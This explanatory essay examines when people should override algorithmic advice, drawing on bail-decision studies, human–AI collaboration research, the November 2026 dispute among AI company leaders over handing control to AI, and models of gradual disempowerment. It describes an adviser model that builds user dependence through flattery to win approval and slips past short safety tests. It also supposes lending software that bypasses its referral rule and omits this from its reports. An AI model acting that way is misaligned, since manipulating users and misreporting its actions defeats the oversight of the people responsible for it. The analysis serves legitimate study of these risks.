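NaviHealth's case managers and Poland's job centre clerks seldom overrode a score, partly because their workplaces discouraged it. American judges are free to override risk scores when they decide whether someone the police have just arrested may go home until trial, and many do so routinely. In one large city, though, most judges seem to have made worse decisions than they would have by always following the score.

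### How a risk score reaches a judge

A judge can release a defendant on a promise to return to court, add conditions such as regular check-ins, demand cash bail or order detention. Dozens of US jurisdictions give judges the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) to help them decide. The PSA uses nine factors to estimate how likely the defendant is to miss a court date, be arrested again, or be arrested for a violent crime, according to APPR's guide for courts, *How the PSA Works*. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) lists the factors as age and eight facts about criminal history. Staff enter this information, and software produces scores and suggests release conditions. Local officials decide in advance which scores lead to which suggestion.

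Few of these tools resemble a modern AI system. Most use older statistical methods, according to *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI and judges. The PSA amounts to a table of points that a clerk could add up by hand.

The other information judges see varies from place to place. In a Utah trial that Imai and colleagues ran, judges made the first decision from a file, without a hearing. The file contained the charges, a paragraph or two from the arresting officer, any criminal record the judge chose to look up and, in randomly selected cases, the PSA.

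### Measuring the quality of an override

The most detailed study of judges' overrides predates the current generation of AI. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examined 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided between 2016 and 2020 in a large mid-Atlantic city with its own risk score. The judges received a report with the scores, a recommendation, and some information that the algorithm did not use, such as whether the defendant was homeless. They generally decided based on the report, before a video hearing that lasted less than five minutes.

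The algorithm recommended detention in about 16% of cases, and judges overrode 54% of those recommendations. They also overrode 12% of its recommendations to release, for an overall override rate of 18%.

It is hard to tell whether these overrides were right. Researchers can see whether someone released against the algorithm's recommendation misses court or gets arrested again, either of which the study calls misconduct, but they can't see what someone the judge detained would have done if released.

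Angelova and colleagues worked around this problem by using the court's rota, which assigned cases to judges more or less at random. The judges therefore saw similar defendants, but some released little more than 70% of them and others over 95%. The researchers plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among the people that judge released, then extended the trend to 100% to estimate the misconduct rate if everyone had been released. They repeated this for defendants below each risk score, which showed how the algorithm would have performed at any given release rate.

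The researchers then compared each judge with the algorithm, setting the algorithm to release the same share of defendants as that judge. A judge who was more lenient than the algorithm's designers but agreed with the algorithm about who was riskiest would therefore do as well as it did, while a judge who was worse at telling risky defendants from safe ones would do worse.

By this measure, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm. On average, their decisions raised the misconduct rate among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. The researchers also estimated that 69% of the judges would have done better by choosing at random whom to release. That figure is much less certain, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 42% to 97%.

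The result depends heavily on extending the trend. Without the random assignment, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could have been anywhere from 0% to 98%, based on the data. But some judges released nearly everyone with a low score, so the researchers did not have to extend the trend far. When they extended it only as far as the most lenient judge and assumed the best case for the rest, at least 87% of judges still did worse.

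The law in this city required judges to consider only the risk of misconduct. They might still have accepted more missed court dates to pursue another aim, such as preventing violence, but the results were similar when the researchers counted only missed court dates, only new arrests or only arrests for violent crimes.

### The judges who did better

The remaining 10% of judges beat the algorithm. They differed from the other judges in how they used information the algorithm lacked. They overrode it about as often, had similar experience, and gave much the same weight to the facts it already used.

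The weaker judges were more reluctant to release people who had no telephone number or lived in another state, although neither fact predicted misconduct particularly well. They were more willing to release people about whom court staff had raised specific concerns, even though those concerns did predict misconduct. They also demanded cash bail more often, while the better judges more often imposed conditions such as treatment for addiction. Judges who had been police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group.

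The weaker judges also overreacted to bad news. After they heard a case in which a defendant already on release was accused of a serious violent crime, their release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points over their next four shifts, while the better judges' rate barely changed. Usually a different judge had released that defendant, and the case provided little information about the next one.

These comparisons are rougher than the main result. The data did not allow a reliable ranking of individual judges, so the "better" group included anyone whose estimated chance of being worse than the algorithm was below 90%, and some of them probably were worse. But judges' results in the first half of their cases predicted their results in the second half fairly well, so the differences were not just luck.

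A court that banned overrides would therefore lose some good ones along with many bad ones. Letting judges decide for themselves whether they are good at overriding probably wouldn't work well, because a defendant they wrongly detain has no chance to prove them wrong.

### Results from other courts

A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, had a different result (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024, *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*). The judge's decisions differed from the PSA's recommendation in about 30% of cases when the judge had not seen it and 25% when the judge had. Seeing it did not make the decisions more accurate. The PSA's recommendations alone would have been less accurate than the judge in predicting missed court dates and new violent crime, mainly because they called for cash bail for too many people who would have caused no trouble.

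The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Ben-Michael and colleagues evaluated the PSA's recommendations as they stood, so a cut-off that was too strict counted against it. Angelova and colleagues adjusted the algorithm's cut-off to match each judge, so they tested only how well it ranked defendants. An algorithm can rank defendants well and still make bad recommendations if its cut-off is in the wrong place.

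In Utah, judges were often harsher than the PSA recommended. Imai and colleagues report that in 53% of cases where judges did not see the PSA, they set cash bail although it would have recommended release without bail. When judges did see it, the figure was 46%. The advice evidently had some influence, but judges still often rejected it.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk scores have had modest effects at most, and find no sign that judges rely on them too much. In Virginia, the influence of a sentencing tool declined over time. These findings are an exception to the pattern of automation bias, but the good studies cover only a few tools, nearly all in the United States.

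Advice does influence judges, however. Albright found in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* that lenient recommendations increased lenient bail decisions by 30 to 40% in borderline cases, possibly because they made leniency less risky for the judge. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that just before standing for re-election, judges were much more likely to follow advice to detain, with little change in misconduct by defendants. Releasing the wrong person had become riskier for the judges personally in those weeks, while their skill had presumably stayed the same.

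### When people and AI decide together

Research on other tasks also suggests that human involvement can make an AI's results worse. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The combination usually did better than people alone, but on average it did worse than whichever of people or AI did better alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

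The average combines two opposite results. Adding people made the AI's results worse by 0.54 standard deviations when the AI was better than the people, but when the people were better, the combination outperformed both by 0.46. In over 95% of the setups, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an earlier experiment that used the same procedure for different tasks. The AI was right 73% of the time in both tasks below.

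| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

People who are good at a task also seem to be good at knowing when to trust themselves. People who were barely better than chance at spotting fake reviews could not tell which of the AI's answers to reject.

In *AutoAnalysis* (2026), the same researchers updated the analysis, using AI agents to find and code 420 papers on generative AI. People working with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the two did better alone, by 0.35. The 0.35 figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 results, because few experiments had tested the AI alone. Results were better when people and AI handled different parts of the task, though those experiments may have differed in other ways.

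Part of the problem may be that people in experiments rarely get a chance to learn. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalysed the papers behind the 2024 results and found that most did not tell participants whether their answers were right. Combinations of humans and AI did somewhat better in the studies that gave this feedback. Judges find out whether they were right only about the people they release.

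### The argument for deferring

The argument for deferring is that if an AI is more accurate than the person checking it, the person should accept its judgment, because overriding it will add more errors than it removes. A defendant whom a judge wrongly detains against the algorithm's advice is harmed as much as one wrongly detained on its advice.

A reviewer who catches most of an AI's errors can still make its decisions less accurate overall. Suppose an AI is right in 95 of 100 cases, and a reviewer catches three of its five errors but also rejects 10% of its correct answers. She fixes three decisions and spoils nine or ten, so accuracy falls to 88.5%. She would break even only if she rejected about 3% of the correct answers. If the AI improved to 99% and she still caught 60% of its errors, that limit would fall to 0.6%. As the AI improves, a reviewer has to be more selective and has fewer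 errors to learn from.

The AI's higher average accuracy is not enough to justify deferring to it. A reviewer who is less accurate overall can still improve on the AI's decisions if she overrides it only when she has relevant information that it lacks, as the best judges seem to have done. The case for deferring therefore depends on who is right when they disagree, and the evidence on that mostly favours the AI. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) drew the same conclusion from earlier experiments, in which people typically misjudged when to depart from an algorithm's advice.

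### Replies to the argument

Developers measure an AI's accuracy on past cases, and it may do worse when circumstances change. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found too little evidence to say how well particular risk scores would work outside the settings where researchers had tested them. Records of past cases can also mislead, because they show whom the police arrested and not everyone who committed a crime. These problems are a good reason to keep testing an AI after introducing it, but a weaker reason to trust the reviewer, who may find new circumstances just as confusing. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes an experiment on three difficult tasks in which people working with an AI did no better than the AI alone on unfamiliar kinds of cases.

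Another reply is that one algorithm can repeat the same mistake in every court that uses it, while judges make different mistakes, and an accuracy figure does not show this difference. Combining human and AI judgments can also help when their errors differ. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses in which groups of people and AI models together were more accurate than either kind alone, because their errors tended to cancel out. This supports keeping people who can make their own diagnoses, but not giving one person the final decision, since no single member of a group can override the rest.

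The reply about values is harder to answer. Someone has to decide whether a 20% chance of rearrest justifies detention, however accurate the score is. Imai and colleagues add that a risk score predicts only what will happen if the judge does not intervene. Cash bail may prevent a crime by one defendant and make no difference to another with the same score. Weighing the crimes prevented against the people detained unnecessarily is also a question of values. Angelova and colleagues could set much of this aside because the law gave judges a single aim, and because they compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. Their results therefore do not show how many people the city should have released.

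Judges can override a risk score to act on values it leaves out. Virginia's sentencing tool would have lengthened young people's sentences, according to *Ghosting the Machine* (2023), but judges systematically departed from its advice and were more lenient. The same discretion also let them give Black defendants harsher sentences than others with the same score. When the disagreement is about values, it is often better to change the cut-off openly for everyone than to rely on each judge to override the score.

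Finally, overriding might be justified as insurance against a rare but serious failure. Suppose a reviewer's overrides add one error per 100 cases while the AI works normally and prevent 15 per 100 while it is failing. They reduce total errors only if the AI is failing more than about 6% of the time. If it fails less often, the overrides are justified only if the errors they prevent are worse than the ones they add.

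The ability to override an algorithm is also only a safeguard if people use it when the algorithm is wrong. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) cites an experiment by Sele and Chugunova in which people monitoring an algorithm were less likely to step in on its least accurate recommendations. The doctors in the heart-sound trial did somewhat better, but still accepted 42% of the recommendations when all of them were wrong.

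The insurance argument is therefore a poor reason for judges to override often, but a better reason for them to keep the ability to do so. A judge could follow a good algorithm in almost every case and still be able to take over, as this city's judges had to in March 2020, when the pandemic stopped the interviews that the risk assessment relied on. None of the studies of judges measured whether following the score for years would erode that ability, and Vaccaro and colleagues say their estimates do not cover whether people keep their skills either.

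### The dispute of November 2026

In November 2026, leaders of AI companies argued publicly about a much larger version of this question. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported for Axios that some Anthropic employees believed humanity would, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent AI, citing people familiar with the company's internal discussions. As she described it, their argument for deferring was that once AI can demonstrably prevent disasters or cure diseases better than people can, refusing to hand over control becomes irrational or even unethical. Supporters said people should likewise let self-driving cars take over once statistics show that the cars are safer.

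Mills also quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who said in February that people would want to hand life-critical cases over to AI. He also said there would be many cases where people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. Anthropic told Mills that Amodei had often advocated human control and that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. Castro (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, a Newsweek report, that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called a gradual handover a "terrible idea".

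Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He said Axios had blurred the difference between letting AI govern society and letting it complete a particular task from beginning to end. He opposed letting AI govern, and said it should remain subject to democratic processes even if giving it power would be more efficient. He thought automating whole tasks was clearly desirable in many cases, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, but that some uses, such as AI developing its successors without adequate human supervision, might need to slow down or stop. Axios stood by its report.

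The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026) pointed out that Amodei's post did not address his earlier remarks. His remark about life-critical cases fits his distinction reasonably well, since it could refer to tasks such as driving. A passage in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* fits less easily. It describes an economy in which AI systems would distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in people. That sounds more like governing, although he raised it as a possibility and was not necessarily recommending it.

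Amodei also accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products" (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). Castro notes that Altman's stated position resembles Amodei's. As reported, neither position explains how a person would keep the ability to override a system that does most of the work.

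The distinction between governing and completing a task is useful because it gives a reason to keep people in charge even if they aren't more accurate. But a bail decision involves both. An algorithm could complete one, as a self-driving car completes a journey, and in doing so it would determine whether the state locks someone up. The comparison with self-driving cars works best where almost everyone agrees on what counts as a failure and can see it when it happens. In bail decisions, people disagree about how much risk justifies detention, and nobody sees the crime-free months that a wrongly detained defendant would have spent at home.

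## How many small deferrals could add up to loss of control

Amodei's distinction between letting AI govern society and letting it complete tasks works only if the two stay separate. If banks, hospitals, courts and ministries each hand over enough tasks, people could lose their say over how society runs, even though no one proposed it. The argument for this possibility begins with small losses like the loan officer's.

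### The argument in steps

Suppose a bank relies on AI software to decide who gets credit, and has lost most of the staff and skill needed to work without it. The bank then reorganises around the software. It promises applicants an answer within minutes, closes its training scheme and takes on far more applications than people could read. Going back would now mean breaking that promise and spending years on training. The bank cannot hire experienced staff from other banks, because they have done the same. If parliament later objects to how the software makes its decisions, little changes, because the banks have no other way to lend.

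The evidence is strongest for the early steps and runs out by the last one.

| Step | Evidence so far | What is still inferred |
|---|---|---|
| People rely on the AI more | Analysts mostly adopted an agent's randomly assigned preferences, and experienced programmers approved fewer actions by hand than new users | Whether reliance keeps growing over years |
| Skills and fallbacks shrink | Developers learned less about a new library when they had an AI assistant, and Klarna ran short of staff, but the results for doctors conflict | How large the losses are and how long they last |
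| Organisations reorganise around the AI | NaviHealth tied staff targets to an algorithm's forecasts | How often such changes are hard to undo |
| Going back becomes costly | Klarna did go back, which counts against this step | When the cost would become prohibitive |
| Collective decisions stop responding to objections | None | The whole step |

A sequence like this is less likely than any single step in it. If each of the five steps had a 70% chance of following from the one before, all five would happen about 17% of the time.

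Widespread reliance is also not enough to reach the last step. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way to get it back. It notes that people routinely delegate decisions while keeping ways to change the goals, the rules and who is in charge. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, similarly finds that deference is not harmful in itself and that the harm depends on its effects, such as whether it leaves people with a distorted picture of reality or with value judgements that are not really their own. A country whose banks all use lending software has therefore not lost control if parliament can still change the lending rules and the banks can still comply. Anyone arguing that deferrals add up to loss of control has to show that they destroy people's means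 of taking decisions back.

### An adviser that can only talk

AI safety researchers have long considered keeping a powerful AI system safe by only letting it answer questions. People can ignore its answers, so the system seems unable to do anything by itself. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, uses a mathematical model to show how this protection can weaken. A person can ignore any single answer, but they may ignore fewer and fewer over a long relationship with the system. His example is someone who asks an assistant for driving directions, finds that it is usually right and stops checking. A year later, they follow every turn and could not work out the route alone.

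The model tracks reliance, *e*, which is the share of the person's behaviour that follows the advice. The rest of the time, the person does what they would have done anyway. After each round of advice, reliance changes as follows:

e(next) = (1 − d)e + h(1 − e)

Here *h* is how strongly the adviser's messages build reliance, and *d* is how quickly reliance decays. The factor (1 − e) makes messages add less reliance when the person already follows most of the advice.

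Suppose h is 0.10, d is 0.05 and the person starts with no reliance. Reliance is 0.10 after one round, 0.185 after two and about 0.54 after ten. It then levels off towards h/(h + d), or 0.67, where each round's gain (10% of the remaining 0.33) equals its loss (5% of 0.67). If the adviser stopped building reliance after the tenth round, it would take about 14 rounds to fall from 0.54 to 0.27, twice as long as it took to rise from 0.27 to 0.54.

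Oberman then asks when an adviser would gain from building reliance. The adviser in his model has no goal of taking control, and its only reward is the user's approval of each message. A flattering message that encourages dependence is slightly less useful than a straight answer, so it costs some approval, *c*, straight away. But people who already rely on the adviser question it less and rate the same answers more highly, which adds *a* × *e* to its approval in every later round. Building reliance is therefore an investment, and it pays only if the adviser gives enough weight to the future. If *g* is the weight of each round relative to the one before, and the relationship has no fixed end, a first reliance-building message pays when:

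g > c / (ah + c(1 − d))

In one of the paper's examples, reliance builds slowly and does not decay (h = 0.01, d = 0, c = 0.1, a = 1). The threshold for g is then about 0.91, so an adviser with g = 0.95 would build reliance in an open-ended relationship. In a session of fixed length, there might be too few later rounds to make up for the initial loss. A reliance-building message in the first round loses the adviser 0.1 and adds 0.01 to approval in each later round. In a 15-round session, the gains from the 14 later rounds total about 0.097 after discounting, which is less than the loss. A 16th round raises the total to 0.102, which is more than the loss. The same adviser with the same reward would therefore give only straight answers in 15-round sessions but start building reliance in 16-round ones. A safety test that used short conversations could miss this behavior.

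In the model, the person loses the ability to guarantee an outcome. In the same example, they would always choose a hard but worthwhile task if left alone, but the adviser recommends an easier one. At a reliance of 0.54, they can be sure of doing the worthwhile task only 46% of the time. An adviser that always recommended the worthwhile task would do no harm, but the person would be no better able to resist if its advice changed.

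### Which safeguards work in the model

A company might check before release that no single message could change a user's behaviour much. In Oberman's model, this check does not detect rising reliance, because a message can change behaviour by at most the current level of reliance. If the test's limit is set at that level, every message passes, even as the level rises.

Two other safeguards work better. A limit on reliance that the adviser cannot influence also limits how much control the person can lose. Frequent resets, which return reliance to its starting point, can make sessions too short for the adviser to benefit from building reliance. Neither safeguard reverses earlier decisions, so someone who was talked into a bad loan still has the loan after a reset. A limit also blocks good advice along with bad, and resets discard context that makes an assistant useful.

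Resets and limits would be harder to apply to real people than to the model. A company can erase what an assistant remembers about a user, but the user still remembers that the assistant was usually right. Oberman accounts for this by letting a trusting user start each session with high reliance, and resets then help much less. A limit is also hard to enforce, though an employer could impose one crudely by withholding the software for one case in five.

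The model's most important omission for the ability to override is loss of skill, which makes the model too optimistic. In the model, a person's unaided ability never changes, so when their reliance falls, they are as capable as on the first day. But someone who has followed directions for a year could decide to ignore them and still not know the way. Oberman acknowledges that neither safeguard would prevent this.

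The model is probably too pessimistic in another respect. People in it either follow advice or ignore it, but a real driver might infer from a recommended turn that there is traffic ahead and choose a third route. The model also leaves out changes in what people want, and it treats reliance as a single number, although someone might trust an assistant about roads but not about money. Its values for h and d are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for real users. The model shows that a system that can only talk may gain influence just by being rewarded for approval, but not how often this happens.

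Oberman's guarantees cover one relationship at a time. People must enforce any outside limit on reliance, and he points out that those people may use AI themselves.

### When a whole profession learns less

Klarna could rebuild its customer service because it could still hire people who knew how to do the work. A firm that loses a skill can recover it much more easily if the skill survives elsewhere. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models how a skill might disappear everywhere.

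In the model, a good decision needs both general and specific knowledge, and specific knowledge is worthless without general knowledge. A lender, for example, needs general knowledge of how businesses fail and how accounts can mislead, and specific knowledge about the applicant. Studying a case produces both kinds, but each person's contribution to general knowledge is too small to benefit them noticeably, so they study only as much as helps with their own cases. General knowledge also goes out of date as the world changes, so people have to keep renewing it.

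In the basic model, AI gives advice about specific cases but adds nothing to general knowledge. The better its advice, the less reason people have to study. They then contribute less to general knowledge, which makes studying less useful for the people who come next, who study even less. Everyone acts sensibly throughout, and each person's decisions may improve at first.

The outcome depends on how strongly people's effort responds to its payoff, which economists call elasticity. The critical value is four, at which a 10% fall in the payoff from studying would cut effort by about a third. If elasticity is below four, general knowledge settles at a lower level than it would without AI, but it recovers from shocks. Above four, there is a tipping point. A community that starts with enough general knowledge keeps it, but one that falls below the tipping point eventually loses all of it. More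 accurate AI raises the tipping point, and beyond a certain accuracy every community eventually loses all its general knowledge.

The model therefore implies that AI can be too accurate. More accurate advice makes people better off up to a point, after which the loss of general knowledge outweighs the gain. If knowledge has already fallen too far, the best policy in the model is to suspend AI advice until knowledge recovers, then permanently limit its accuracy. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (Kallel and El Louadi, 2026), a critique of the model, calls this politically infeasible. It would mean deliberately giving patients or borrowers worse advice for the sake of people who come later. Acemoglu and colleagues also find that sharing human knowledge more widely always helps, which seems a much easier policy to defend.

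A study cited by Kallel and El Louadi offers some evidence for the mechanism. It found that the number of questions on Stack Overflow, a public site where programmers help each other, fell by about a quarter relative to comparable platforms in the six months after ChatGPT's release. Programmers who once worked through a problem in public now often ask a chatbot. But they may also have moved their discussions to private chats and company websites, which the study could not measure. And if they use the time they save to work on harder problems, they might add more to general knowledge than before.

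The most important quantity in the model is how strongly effort responds to AI, and Kallel and El Louadi point out that the paper presenting the model does not estimate it. It probably varies by profession. According to the Stone Center's summary of the model, *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), AI would erode knowledge but not eliminate it in professions with mandatory training. Doctors, for example, have to pass exams however good the software is. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that the model treats everyone in a given period as identical and has no overlap between generations. Real professions include older members who learned before AI and can teach, as well as people who study because they enjoy it, and Robbins argues that including them would change the model's results on stability.

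The assumption that AI adds no general knowledge is already wrong in some fields. Acemoglu and colleagues mention theorem proving and the search for faster algorithms, where a computer can check whether a new result is correct. When they let AI contribute general knowledge in their model, total collapse no longer happens, although more accurate advice still reduces what people learn. But this helps people override AI less than the result suggests, because the model treats new knowledge as available to everyone. A lender can use a discovery about business failures to check the software only if she understands it.

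Total collapse is the least plausible of the model's results, since it requires people to cut their effort very sharply. But even in the milder result, better AI advice leaves a profession knowing less than it otherwise would. That result is more relevant here, because a profession could lose the ability to check an AI long before it knew nothing.

### When institutions need people less

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a future in which people know exactly what they object to but no one has to listen to them, whereas so far people have wanted to object but lacked the knowledge to do it well.

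"Gradual Disempowerment" argues that economies, states and cultures serve people's interests reasonably well because people steer them directly, for example by voting or choosing what to buy, and because institutions need people to function. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers, and even a dictator needs soldiers who will follow orders. In the US, labour receives about 60% of national income, and consumer spending accounts for about 70% of it. If AI does the work, generates the profits that governments tax and replaces people in the security services, institutions have less reason to give people what they want.

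Workers who strike try to override a decision by withdrawing work that the employer needs. If AI can do that work, they keep the right to strike, but striking loses most of its effect. A soldier's refusal to fire on a crowd could lose its effect in the same way if the army no longer needs him to do it.

In this account, competition drives the process. A company that insists on close human oversight is slower and more expensive than one that doesn't, and may lose its customers. Kulveit and colleagues also describe "anticipatory disinvestment", in which people and firms stop investing in a skill because they expect AI to take it over. A student who thinks software will soon read all company accounts has little reason to learn to read them. If enough students don't learn, banks will need the software whether or not the prediction was right.

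Kulveit and colleagues argue that when a government steps in where markets fail, it can move the problem somewhere else. Suppose a state taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income. People are then secure, but they depend on the state's payments, and the state no longer depends on their taxes. Companies that profit from automation can also spend some of that money on influencing the government that regulates them. All of this could happen even if no AI system seeks power and each does exactly what its owner asks.

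The closest thing to evidence comes from states that live on oil revenue, which have often been less answerable to their citizens. But Norway earns a great deal from oil and remains a democracy, so the effect isn't automatic. Pensioners also complicate the argument, because most of them neither work nor serve in the army, yet democratic governments pay close attention to them because they vote. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that pensioners live in states that still depend on everyone else, and that nobody has seen a democracy that needed none of its citizens. That is true, but it also means nobody knows whether voting rights would survive in such a democracy. The disagreement is largely about whether formal power can last without economic power.

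*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios for assuming that AI progress will continue without interruption. Rapid progress since 2025 has made that assumption easier to accept. However, whether institutions stop needing people also depends on laws and public opposition, which affect how companies and governments use AI.

### Dependence that feeds itself

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), a paper on AI and national security, describes how dependence on AI could become irreversible through decisions that each save time or money and seem reasonable. At first, AI systems write emails and do administrative work. As they take on more, business becomes faster and more complex, and companies need more AI just to keep up. Eventually, essential services cannot run without AI, and people no longer have the skills to take over. Armies face a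 similar problem, since a country that removed AI from its forces would be at the mercy of one that kept it.

Hendrycks and colleagues offer no data for this, but the first part has a small-scale parallel in programming. Programmers who use auto mode produce more changes for someone to review. If a company uses AI to review them, it has adopted a second AI system to handle the output of the first, and it would then have difficulty removing either one alone.

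The later stage, when people can no longer go back, is much less certain. Hendrycks and colleagues compare AI to the power grid, which nobody could switch off without immense harm. The comparison supports their claim that people could come to depend on AI, but not that they would lose control of it. People have depended on electricity for a century, and governments still decide where power stations go and what they may burn, because engineers understand the grid and can change it piece by piece. Dependence on AI would be more dangerous if nobody could judge whether the AI was working properly or replace it one part at a time.

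It may also be hard to tell how far the process has gone. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that small decreases in human control might go undetected until people have ceded authority. It lists research priorities from Kulveit and colleagues, including finding the thresholds beyond which human influence is critically weakened. Nobody has found these thresholds yet, so nobody can say how close a bank or an army is to one.

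### Many users of one model

Small losses could also add up more suddenly if everyone makes the same mistake at once. Suppose five banks each wrongly refuse one sound business in ten. If their mistakes are unrelated, a sound business that applies to all five has a one in 100,000 chance of being refused by every one. If all five use the same software and data, they make the same mistakes, so the chance rises to one in ten and applying to another bank no longer helps, even though each bank is as accurate as before.

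*Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) credits Kleinberg and Raghavan with formalising this problem in 2021. They showed that a shared scoring rule can look like the best choice to each organisation that adopts it and still leave society worse off than if evaluators had made noisier, independent judgements. A bank that found the rule made fewer errors than its own staff would adopt it. It would have no reason to consider the harm to applicants who could no longer get a different decision elsewhere.

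Using different companies' models may not help much. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors of GPT-4o (an older OpenAI model), Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions whose outcomes were already known. The correlations between pairs of models ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 means their errors rose and fell exactly together. One likely reason is that the models were trained on much of the same internet text.

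Those figures probably exaggerate how alike the models are. Some of the answers may have been in the training data, which would make models right on the same questions. Even independent experts share forecasting errors, because when something unlikely happens, everyone who sensibly called it unlikely is wrong in the same direction. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) also points out that two models that both get easy questions right and hard ones wrong will agree often, even if neither has influenced the other. Whether models agree too much depends on what they are compared with. A useful comparison would be the agreement among human forecasters on the same questions, since the models would replace human judgement.

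Shared judgement calls are a clearer risk than shared factual errors. When the agent in the Greenfields trial was assigned no preference, it nearly always made the same choices. If a hundred analysts at a hundred firms followed it, their reports would appear to confirm each other, and a reader might be very confident in conclusions that rested on little more than one judgement.

Mistakes are also harder to notice when people rely on the same AI system. People often discover that they are wrong when someone else reaches a different answer, as when a patient gets a second opinion, but a second opinion is much less useful if both doctors use the same software. Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, find in a theoretical model that replacing several specialised systems, each trained on local or topic-specific data, with one global system makes people's beliefs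 less accurate on at least one subject. This is a reason to keep several systems even if one is better on average.

A gradual loss of control could become an emergency if many organizations' systems share the same error. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes gradual loss of control as smaller disruptions that accumulate and weaken society until a critical event sets off a catastrophe. A bank whose software failed could borrow staff from another bank, but if every bank's software failed on the same day, they would all need the same few people.

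### Whether people would relearn the skills

The most natural objection is that people who lose a skill can relearn it. Klarna changed course once its service got worse, and in Oberman's model, reliance decays when nothing maintains it. AI might even help people relearn skills, as detection software may have helped some trainees learn colonoscopy.

This is a good reason to doubt that most losses will be permanent. It is strongest while people who learned the work without AI can still teach it. After a generation, people might have only books, recordings and the AI to learn from. An AI could teach a loan officer to read accounts, but she would have trouble learning to recognise the AI's blind spots from the AI itself. She would also need real cases to practise on, and customers would get slower and worse decisions while she learned.

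How long it takes to recover also matters. A firm that needs two years to retrain its staff can eventually regain control, but it has no usable fallback until then. That might be tolerable for customer service but disastrous for a hospital or an air force. The accountants who forgot routine tasks while an automated system did them could presumably relearn them, but not in time to take over on the day the system went down.

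### Whether competitors would correct the mistakes

Another objection is that one firm's bad decisions create opportunities for its competitors. If lending software refuses loans to sound businesses, a bank with good human judgement can lend to them and profit. Competition would then reward firms for keeping people who can disagree with the software, which is the opposite of what Kulveit and colleagues expect.

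Both effects are real, and which is stronger depends on the kind of mistake. Competitors can exploit a frequent error if they can see it and have a different way of making the decision. Klarna's customers could tell that the service had got worse. A lender has more trouble spotting a good business that every bank refuses, because a business that never gets a loan may never show that it could have repaid one. Courts and welfare offices have no competitors to exploit their mistakes.

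Rare failures are a bigger problem for this objection. Suppose a bank spends 2% of its yearly revenue to keep enough skilled staff to work without the software. The software fails badly once in 20 years, and a bank without a fallback then loses 30% of a year's revenue. That loss averages 1.5% a year, so the bank saves money by letting the staff go. Its competitors make the same calculation, so when the software fails, customers cannot simply move to another bank, and the harm to the economy may be many times the loss any bank counted. A bank that kept its staff might do very well that year, but it would first have to survive 19 years of higher costs.

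### Whether dependence is anything new

People have always depended on work they could not do or check themselves. Few passengers can fly a plane, and few people could grow their own food. Many skills have disappeared without anyone missing them. Kallel and El Louadi note that people have long raised similar alarms about technology and the mind, which is a reason to be sceptical of the alarm about AI.

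Kulveit and colleagues reply that earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people to do the rest. A calculator does arithmetic, but someone still has to know which sum to do and what the answer means. AI can increasingly do that part too. This difference is real, but it does not show that the result will be harmful. People also have better reason to hand over a task when a machine can do more of it.

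Depending on experts has usually been safe because other people could judge the experts and overrule them. A passenger can't judge the pilot, but other pilots, accident investigators and regulators can, and they have the authority to ground the plane. A borrower who can't judge a bank's lending software is in a similar position as long as someone at the regulator can. She would be much less safe if the regulator's staff had also stopped reading accounts and used the same software to check the bank's decisions.

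## How AI systems that evade restrictions differ

Active loss of control begins when an AI system acts against limits that people have set for it. Suppose a bank tells its software to refer every large loan to a loan officer, but the software approves some of them itself and omits this from its reports. Retraining the loan officer would not help, because she never sees those files. By contrast, reliance on the software could leave her unable to overrule it even if it did exactly what the bank asked.

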